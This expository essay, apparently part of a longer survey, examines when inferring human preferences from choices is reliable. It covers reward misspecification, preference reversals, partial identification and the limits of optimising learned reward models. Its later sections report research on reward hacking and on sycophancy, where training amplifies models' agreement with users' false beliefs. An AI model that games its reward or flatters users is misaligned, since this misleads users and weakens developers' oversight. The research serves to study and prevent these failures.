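In the economists' version of the softmax rule, a person also takes into account the random payoffs she expects at later choices. Suppose she can go left to a beach worth 1, or right to a square with three cafés worth 0 each. With three chances of a good random payoff, the square is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, so she goes right 52% of the time. An analyst who assumes that she expects to act perfectly later will infer that a café is worth 0.1 more than the beach. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the random payoffs represent. The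 square is the better choice for her if they are real pleasures, such as fancying one café's cake that day, but she would be better off at the beach if they only stand for errors.

### Assuming perfect choices

The optimality model, which assumes that people never take a suboptimal action, tolerates no misspecification, even under the weaker standard. In Skalse and Abate's version, the model uses only which actions a person takes, not how often she takes each. If the walker takes the right path even occasionally, the model treats both paths as optimal and implies that she is indifferent. The softmax model tolerates some errors because her behaviour also reflects the overall size of her rewards, which doesn't affect the ranking, so errors that change only the apparent size are harmless. The optimality model uses only the set of optimal actions, so any error in that set changes the conclusion.

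| The analyst assumes | What is really true | Same best policies guaranteed? | Same full ranking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Softmax with a different β | Yes | Yes |
| Softmax | Another rule that makes optimal actions likeliest | Yes | No |
| Softmax | A rule that sometimes makes a worse action likeliest | No | No |
| Perfect choices | Any other rule | No | No |
| Softmax or perfect choices | The same rule with a different discount factor or different transition probabilities | No | No |

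An analyst could treat rare actions as slips instead of optimal choices, but that would change the behavioural model.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Under both standards, a reward either passes or fails. To separate small errors from large ones, Skalse and Abate define a distance between rewards. They first replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, measuring size by the square root of the sum of squares. They then divide the result by its size, so that units don't matter. If s(R) is the standardised reward, the distance is

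d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

This distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In a single choice between three options worth 2, 1 and 0, swapping the values of the second and third options gives a distance of 0.5. With only two options, the distance is 0 if the analyst ranks them correctly and 1 if the analyst reverses them.

Ordinary distance, without the standardisation, would be misleading. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it a long way without changing any decision, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but recommend opposite actions. The standardised distance is more closely related to what mistakes cost. Suppose an AI system replaces one policy with another that R_H ranks at least as high. Skalse and Abate prove that the loss in true reward is at most

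U × d(R\*, R_H) × (true value of the best policy − true value of the worst)

where U is a constant for the environment. A similar lower bound shows that if the distance is large, some such replacement really does cost a lot.

### When a small error reverses a preference

Suppose a commuter chooses between a tram and a bus, and habit adds 0.2 to the log-odds of taking the bus. An analyst who doesn't know this fits the softmax model with β = 1.

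| True advantage of the tram | Tram share without the habit | Observed tram share | Inferred advantage of the tram | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | −0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 86% | 1.8 | 0 |

The same modelling error reverses the first preference but not the second. In the first case, a change of only 5 percentage points in behaviour produces the largest possible error in the reward.

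Skalse and Abate prove that such cases are unavoidable. They ask when a model guarantees an error of at most ε in the reward if the person's policy is always within δ of what the model predicts. The condition is that any two rewards more than ε apart must lead to policies more than δ apart:

d(R₁, R₂) > ε implies that the distance between f(R₁) and f(R₂) is more than δ

If the distance between policies behaves like ordinary distance, no continuous behavioural model meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. This is because a tiny reward and its opposite both produce almost the same behaviour as no reward at all. For example, the commuter splits her trips almost equally whether the tram's advantage is 0.001 or −0.001.

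The result is also relevant to sampling error. Even if the model is exactly right, the choice shares in a limited sample differ slightly from the true ones.

Skalse and Abate point out that this proof uses rewards very close to zero, which few people are likely to have. They also prove that requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour. If the walker values the left path at only 0.1 more than the right one, an analyst could add 100 to the reward for both paths and subtract 100 at both destinations. Every reward would then be large, but her choices would still depend on the 0.1 difference.

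It helps to assume a minimum size for the differences that affect choices. If the analyst knew that one form of transport gave a traveller at least 1 unit more reward than the other, the model would predict that the traveller chooses it at least 73% of the time. Only an error of at least 23 percentage points could then hide the traveller's preference.

With three or more options, very large reward differences can also make the inferred reward sensitive to small modelling errors. Suppose one person values three options at 0, −10 and −20, and another values them at 0, −20 and −10. Both choose the first option all but about once in 22,000 choices, so their behaviour is almost identical. But they rank the other two options in opposite orders, and the distance between their rewards is 0.5. A slight error in how the analyst models rare choices could therefore lead to mistaking one person's reward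 for the other's.

### Wrong discounting and wrong dynamics

Small errors about discounting can distort the inferred reward even when the preferences are not close to zero. Suppose a person can stay at home, which is worth 0, or climb a hill. The climb is worth −9 now, and the view is worth 10 one step later. Her discount factor is 0.95, so the trip is worth −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5, and she goes 62% of the time.

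An analyst who thinks her discount factor is 0.94 will accept any pair of rewards for which

(reward for the climb) + 0.94 × (reward for the view) = 0.5

One such pair, 94.5 for the climb and −100 for the view, fits her behaviour perfectly. But at her true discount factor it makes the trip worth 94.5 − 95 = −0.5, so a system that used this reward would advise her to stay at home. If the analyst already knew that the climb's reward is −9, he would infer that the view is worth 10.1 instead of 10, and the advice would be right.

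Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If potential shaping doesn't change the behaviour a model predicts, then any error in the discount factor, however small, means the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. The distance between the inferred and true rewards is also not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

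The standard used here compares both rewards at the same discount factor. If the system also planned with 0.94, the two errors would cancel and it would advise her to go. But it would then only recommend what she already does most often, which doesn't require an inferred reward.

Errors about transition probabilities have the same effect, as an example adapted from Skalse and Abate shows. A person crosses a dry floor marked in squares, and usually steps to the right. The analyst thinks the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to end in the square on the right, the one above it or the one below it. He could explain her behaviour with a reward of −3 for landing in the square on the right and 3 for landing in either of the other two, because he would expect a step to the right to earn 1 on average. On the real floor, she always lands in the square on the right, so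 this reward gives her −3 for every step she takes in that direction.

Both examples depend on strange rewards that happen to fit. Skalse and Abate show that choosing among the fitting rewards by a fixed rule doesn't restore the exact guarantees, because for some true rewards the rule picks the wrong one. Restricting both the rewards the person may have and the rewards the algorithm may return can help. For instance, if rewards can depend only on the state and the action, the analyst cannot use the −3 and the 3. But the restriction has to be true of the person. Even then, the softmax model preserves the full ranking only if the wrong transition probabilities have the same effect on behaviour as a change in β.

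With stronger assumptions, errors in the dynamics can stay small. Zolnouri and Cayci study a system that estimates hidden states from an imperfect model. Each step adds an error to the system's beliefs, but earlier errors fade if the hidden state soon becomes nearly independent of its past. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that after t steps the expected error in the beliefs is at most (1 − α^t) / (1 − α) times a bound on the error added at one step, where α is below 1 and measures how slowly errors fade. If α is 0.5, the expected error never exceeds twice the one-step bound.

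### Worst cases and typical cases

These impossibility results show that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur. *Human irrationality* gives some evidence on their frequency, using simulated people with biases taken from psychology. As Skalse and Abate summarise it, a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

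Errors in the inferred reward can be very large. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the exact planner that assumed near-perfect planning recovered little of the reward when the simulated person followed the softmax rule. This is consistent with the theorem that the optimality model is not robust to any misspecification, although it is one result from a small grid world.

Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied a different error in 2020, in which the analyst is wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate report that the consequences are catastrophic in some cases. Suppose a fence blocks the left path and the analyst doesn't know. He will see the walker take the right path every time and conclude that she strongly prefers the car park to the beach. Other errors of this kind do less harm. If he wrongly thinks there is also a third path, to a viewpoint, he will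 wrongly conclude that she dislikes the viewpoint. But he will still rank the beach and the car park correctly, because under the softmax rule the odds between the two real paths don't depend on a third.

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Dragan reached a more hopeful result in 2023. They proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate have three objections:

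- Hong and colleagues measure error by ordinary distance, so a reward can be close to the true one and still recommend the opposite action.
- They assume that a single reward fits the data best, which potential shaping usually makes false.
- Many of their results require "strong log-concavity", and they don't establish whether it usually holds. Roughly, it means that the fit must worsen at some minimum rate as the reward moves away from the best one.

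The last condition is hard to meet when choices are lopsided. For a choice between two options, the curvature of the log-likelihood is p(1 − p) per observation, where p is the probability of choosing the first option. This is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.01 when someone chooses one option 99% of the time. The fit then hardly changes as the inferred reward gap between the options grows, so a small modelling error can greatly change that gap.

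### A bound for slightly mistaken experts

Another bound applies to several environments at once. Villin and colleagues, whose method chooses which environments to observe an expert in, consider an expert who is slightly wrong about the goal or whose choices are noisier than the analyst thinks. They prove that, up to constant factors,

loss from using the inferred reward ≤ estimation error + ε

where ε is the most that the expert's own behaviour falls short of the best possible in any of the available environments. More demonstrations reduce the estimation error but not ε. The inferred reward is therefore about as good a guide as the expert.

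If the only mistake is the noise level, ε is at most proportional to the square of the relative error, so a 20% error gives a limit four times as high as a 10% error. This is consistent with the theorem that a wrong β preserves the full ranking, because Villin and colleagues also give policies credit for being varied. Misjudging β changes the size of the inferred rewards, and so how much reward the system will give up for variety.

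The bound is also compatible with the commuter's reversed preference, because it measures the loss in units of reward, not as a share of what is at stake. When the tram is better by only 0.1, sending her by bus loses 0.1 units of reward per trip. The distance of 1 correctly shows that the advice is backwards, but the bound is a better guide to how much harm the advice does.

The assumptions exclude most of the failures described above. The analyst must know the transition probabilities, and the reward must be a weighted sum of known features of states and actions. A single reward close to the true one must also explain the expert's behaviour in every available environment, and the permitted difference shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of steps in the task. The behaviour of someone who plans well in a simple maze and badly in a complicated one may not fit any single reward.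 The main experiments use simulated experts who follow the assumed rule exactly, so the results don't show how large the extra loss would be with real people.

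## Whether an identification theorem justifies trust in a learned preference model

A proof that ideal data would reveal people's preferences is not yet a reason to trust a model fitted to real choices. To get from one to the other, a developer needs five premises:

- People have a stable preference for their choices to reveal.
- Their choices nearly satisfy the theorem's axioms.
- Nearly satisfying the axioms is enough to make the inferred preferences nearly right.
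- Any ambiguity that the theorem leaves open is harmless for the intended use.
- The learned model stays accurate when a system searches for whatever scores highest.

The theorem supports none of these premises, although it specifies exactly what ambiguity remains. The last two premises depend on what the model is for, so a model can be trustworthy for one purpose but not for another.

### When preferences depend on the question

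Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players considered pairs of bets such as these, in chips worth 25 cents each:

- a safer bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a riskier bet, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

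Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the riskier one. Of the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still asked more for the riskier one.

Such reversals could come from preferences that form a cycle. To check, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash. Only 10% of the reversals involved a cycle. In most of the others, people priced the riskier bet above the sum of cash but chose the cash over the bet. An analyst who collected only choices could therefore find a consistent ranking, as could one who collected only prices, but the two rankings would differ, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the conflict to either analyst.

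The preferences people express can depend heavily on how they are asked. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences on the spot when a decision is complex or unfamiliar.

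The economist Charles Plott replied in 1996 with the "discovered preference hypothesis", which *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes as the view that people have coherent preferences but need incentives and practice before their choices reflect them. Slovic reports some support for this from two teams that eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. However, Sugden and his collaborators found that violations of expected utility often persisted after repeated, paid experience. Markets may also create consistency instead of revealing it. Isoni et al. (2016) point out that prices can pull people's valuations towards irrelevant cues, and that in ordinary markets this effect is very hard to distinguish from the discovery of existing preferences.

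Kahneman gave a more modest reply in emails to Sugden in 2015. He thought people who give conflicting answers often know which one represents them better. In one of his examples, people say whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing either the original ticket or the same amount of cash. Those who first considered the lost ticket often changed their answer to "buy" after considering the lost cash, while those who answered in the other order kept their answers. But Kahneman accepted that some conflicts leave people "dumbfounded", with no answer that seems truer. Sugden doubted that people's views about their "true self" are stable across contexts.

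Marketing researchers have also objected that the case for constructed preferences goes too far, and *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that inherent preferences are everywhere. Both sides could be right about different decisions, and a developer can find out which kind she has by asking raters for the same preference in two ways. If they choose one chatbot answer over another but rate the second higher, there may be no single ranking for a reward model to learn.

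### Excluding mistakes and tolerating small errors

People violate every axiom discussed so far, at rates that depend heavily on the test. A defender of the theorems could reply that the violations are mistakes, and that analysts should remove them before inferring preferences. This requires a way to recognise a mistake. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions:

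- checking whether people understood their options
- asking how confident they were in their choice
- looking for the same pattern in similar tasks without risk, where it is objectively an error

They applied these methods to the kind of violation of independence that Nielsen and Rehbeck had tested with a sure $10 and a chance of $13.50. The check on understanding did not classify the pattern as a mistake, but it also missed many objective errors in the riskless tasks. The comparison with riskless tasks implied that the pattern was a mistake, while the confidence ratings implied that it was a mistake not to show the pattern.

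Bernheim and colleagues found problems with both of the methods that disagreed. People often reported low confidence only because they didn't know whether a gamble would pay off. The riskless tasks produced far fewer matching errors among people who understood that no risk was involved. Until there is a better test, an analyst who removes "mistakes" can estimate very different risk preferences depending on how she identifies those mistakes.

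Nor is it generally true that small violations cause only small errors, since for some people an arbitrarily small error in the behavioural model reverses the inferred preference. But a specific conclusion can still be safe. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers that agree with a user's false belief than to answers that correct it. Let B be the average log-odds with which people choose the agreeing answer, and let ε be the average error in the probabilities that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts for these pairs. If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

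(average score for agreeing) − (average score for correcting) ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Suppose the probabilities all lie between 10% and 90%, and the model is wrong by 2 percentage points on average. The last term is then 0.02 / 0.09, or about 0.22. If B is 0.5, the reward model must favour agreement by at least 0.28, even though the Bradley–Terry model is false. The guarantee is possible because it covers one average instead of the whole reward function. But to use it, a developer would have to estimate ε, which takes many judgements of similar pairs.

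### Predictions that do not require the true reward

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out when every reward that fits the data predicts the same behaviour after a change. In those cases, the prediction doesn't depend on which of these rewards is the true one.

Two rewards could explain why the walker usually chooses the left path to the beach. Either she values the beach at 2 more than the car park, or she doesn't care where she ends up but dislikes the right path (a reward of −2). The table shows how often she would take the left path under each reward after various changes.

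| Change | She wants the beach | She dislikes the right path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| The beach gains a treat worth 1 to her | 95% | 95% |
| All rewards double | 98% | 98% |
| Only the rewards at the destinations double | 98% | 88% |
| The paths swap destinations | 12% | 88% |

The analyst can predict the treat's effect without knowing why she goes left, because the treat adds 1 to the long-run value of the left path in both cases. But he does need to know that the treat is worth 1 to her, in units of the noise.

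To state the general condition, let r_a be the list of rewards for action a in every state. If J is any one of the actions, the rewards that fit the data are exactly those for which

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹

Here F_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, β is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. The analyst can calculate A_a and b_a from the data, but r_J could be anything. Now suppose a policy changes each r_a to H_a r_a + g_a, where the matrix H_a rescales or recombines the rewards and g_a adds known amounts. If A′_a is the new version of A_a, the data identify behaviour under the policy exactly when, for every action a,

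H_a A_a = A′_a H_J

The added amounts g_a do not appear in this condition, so adding them never prevents identification. If the policy changes only the transition probabilities, the condition becomes A_a = A′_a, which usually fails. Removing an option leaves behaviour identified if the removal doesn't also change the available states. Giving one group of people another group's rewards generally leaves behaviour unidentified.

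A model can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about whether people benefit. If all the walker's rewards double, both accounts predict that she will go left 98% of the time. But the expected value of the walk, including the random payoffs, rises by 1.9 if she wants the beach and falls by 0.1 if she only dislikes the right path. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identifying behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying welfare.

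They also show how much this matters in an existing model of American farmland. Paul Scott's model of when landowners plant crops set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, because there was little evidence about their size. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used added data on land sales to test this assumption, and rejected it. The original and corrected models predict the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, which is roughly what a fertiliser tax would cause.

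Predictions are harder to identify when people or firms react to one another. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that the effects of even adding a known amount to a firm's payoffs may then be unidentified. Each firm's rivals are part of its environment, so a change in their behaviour acts like a change in the transition probabilities.

### Searching for the highest score

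A reward model can be accurate about typical answers and still be a bad target for training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a language model that gives three possible answers to a prompt. The learned reward reflects both quality and something irrelevant.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
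| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over the model's ordinary answers, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88. Suppose a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a single answer, the average quality is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84, because the first answer correctly gets a higher reward than the second. With 100, it falls to 0.47, because the third answer usually appears at least once and has the highest reward. More comparisons would eventually correct an error caused by a shortage of data, but only about 4% of random pairs would include the third answer.

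Limited data restrict the benefits of optimisation even if people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation SD. They prove that

gain in true reward ≤ SD × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that training allows from the starting model. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of n normal draws is typically no more than SD × √(2 ln n) above the mean, so the developer cannot expect to do better than that. If 2pM rises from a thousand to a million, the limit rises only from 3.7 to 5.3 standard deviations.

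Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Their formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. The experiment supports the predicted relationship between data and performance, but it doesn't test whether real people's judgements are consistent enough to produce it.

Even with unlimited data and a correct model, optimisation can amplify people's errors. Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and people choose agreeing answers over corrections 73% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly gives agreeing answers a reward 1 higher than corrections. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(1/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. After training, the language model agrees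 40% of the time if β = 1 and 83% if β = 1/3.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this bias in publicly available reward models. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several new answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, where the corrections had scored higher.

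Overall accuracy can hide flaws in a reward model. *CriticHack* (2026) examined Robometer, a reward model for robots that was good overall at telling success from failure. Training robots against it could make them succeed more often but also handle the wrong object more often.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a much more capable system that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions the result is catastrophic unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Each answer to a comparison supplies at most one bit of that information. One condition is that competently pursuing an arbitrary goal would usually lead to something much worse than the present. Under the same conditions, a system that behaved at random would be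 safe because it would not be competent enough to do much damage.

Developers can respond by limiting the optimisation, though an identification theorem doesn't show when to stop. In the example with three answers, four attempts give a better result than either one or 100. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, restricting a system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the system changes and retrain the reward model, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this only slows the problem, with smaller gains each time.

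### The "as if" defence

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a model by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. A model that assumes an expert billiards player calculates the angles may predict his shots well, even if he does no such calculation. By the same reasoning, it may not matter whether a learned reward is what people really want, as long as they choose as if it were.

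This is a good defence for some uses. Skalse and Abate accept that when the goal is to copy someone's behaviour, the inferred preferences don't have to be true. An analyst may not even need preferences to make predictions. Rawat and Rust explain that if past policies varied enough, she can estimate directly how people respond to them.

But economists and AI developers usually infer preferences to go beyond such cases. The two accounts of the walker make the same predictions until the paths swap destinations, so successful predictions before then would not show which to believe. The defence also gives no way to check a claim about welfare, just as predicting Sam's bedtime could not show what was best for him. A system that optimises against a reward makes this worse, because it searches for unusual options on which nobody has tested the model.

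### Four views of the theorems

On the most favourable view, an identification theorem is a conditional guarantee. It lets people test or dispute the assumptions one by one instead of arguing about the conclusion directly. This is valuable when the assumptions are plausible, but if any of them is false, the theorem does not guarantee the conclusion.

Identification theorems are more dependable when they show what data cannot reveal. If two preferences produce the same data when people follow the model exactly, allowing for other kinds of behaviour cannot separate them, because it only adds possible explanations. Results about ambiguity therefore still hold when an analyst relaxes the axioms, but results about uniqueness may not.

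Identification theorems can also show which data to collect. Observing the walker in a second environment can separate her enjoyment of a path from her desire to reach the beach, and choices from three options can reveal disagreements that choices from pairs do not. In the farmland model, land prices provided direct evidence about a quantity that the choices did not determine.

A critic could still object that the theorems' rigour makes people too confident in untested assumptions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give an example with simulated firms that enter and leave a market. The data cannot separately identify a firm's entry costs, its running costs and what it recovers on leaving, so researchers often set one of these to zero. The resulting model is identified and fits perfectly. But setting running costs to zero exaggerates the effect of an entry subsidy, and setting the recovered value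 to zero can even reverse the predicted effect. The theorem is correct in each case, but people are misled when they treat the convenient assumption as a technicality.

### Reporting every answer that fits

The economist Charles Manski has long advocated partial identification, in which an analyst makes only the assumptions she can defend and reports every answer compatible with them and the data.

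Suppose a canteen manager knows that 73% of customers choose dish A over dish B, and 73% choose B over C. Nobody has had to choose between A and C. The table shows what share of customers could choose A over C under different assumptions, ignoring sampling error.

| Assumption | Share choosing A over C |
|---|---|
| None | 0–100% |
| Each choice follows some ranking, which may vary | 46–100% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 50–100% |
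| Strong stochastic transitivity | 73–100% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 88% |

The 46% comes from the triangle inequality, since 0.73 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.46.

If serving A alongside C is worthwhile when at least 40% of customers would choose A, the range of 46–100% is enough to justify doing it. The manager doesn't need to know the exact share or assume that customers agree with one another. But if she needs 60%, the range is too wide to decide. Strong stochastic transitivity would guarantee at least 60%, but people often violate that condition. The Bradley–Terry model's estimate of 88% would make the decision look easy without showing that it depends on the model.

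The manager could offer 100 customers a direct choice between A and C. If about 75% chose A, the result would be more than three standard errors above 60%. If she had to decide without a test, she could follow Manski's recommended rule of minimising the largest possible regret. Serving A could be a mistake by at most 14 percentage points (60 − 46), and not serving it by as many as 40 (100 − 60), so the rule favours serving A.

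A related method, sensitivity analysis, starts from a model and checks how much the answer changes when the model's assumptions change. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) applies it to the distribution of the noise, which affects a prediction both when the analyst estimates the rewards and when she uses them to predict. It finds the smallest and largest predictions over all noise distributions close to the assumed one.

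Such an analysis covers only the assumptions that the analyst varies. For the canteen, the logistic, normal and Laplace curves all predict shares of 85–89%, far above 60%. This agreement doesn't show that the manager's decision is safe, because all three predictions depend on the assumption that each dish has a single score. Without that assumption, the share could be 46%.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, extend partial identification to choices over time. They show that when the analyst wants a single number, such as a policy's average effect on welfare, its possible values form an interval, and they explain how to compute the endpoints. They also provide methods that account for sampling error.

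In the walker example, the width of such an interval depends on what the analyst will assume. Let d be how much more the walker enjoys the left path than the right one, so that the beach is worth 2 − d more to her than the car park. After the paths swap destinations, the right path is better by 2 − 2d. If the analyst can defend assuming that d is between −0.5 and 0.5, he can conclude that the walker will take the right path between 73% and 95% of the time, so a council could safely move its ice-cream van there. If he can only say that d is between −1.5 and 1.5, the range is 27% to 99%, and the council should find out more about the paths before moving the van.
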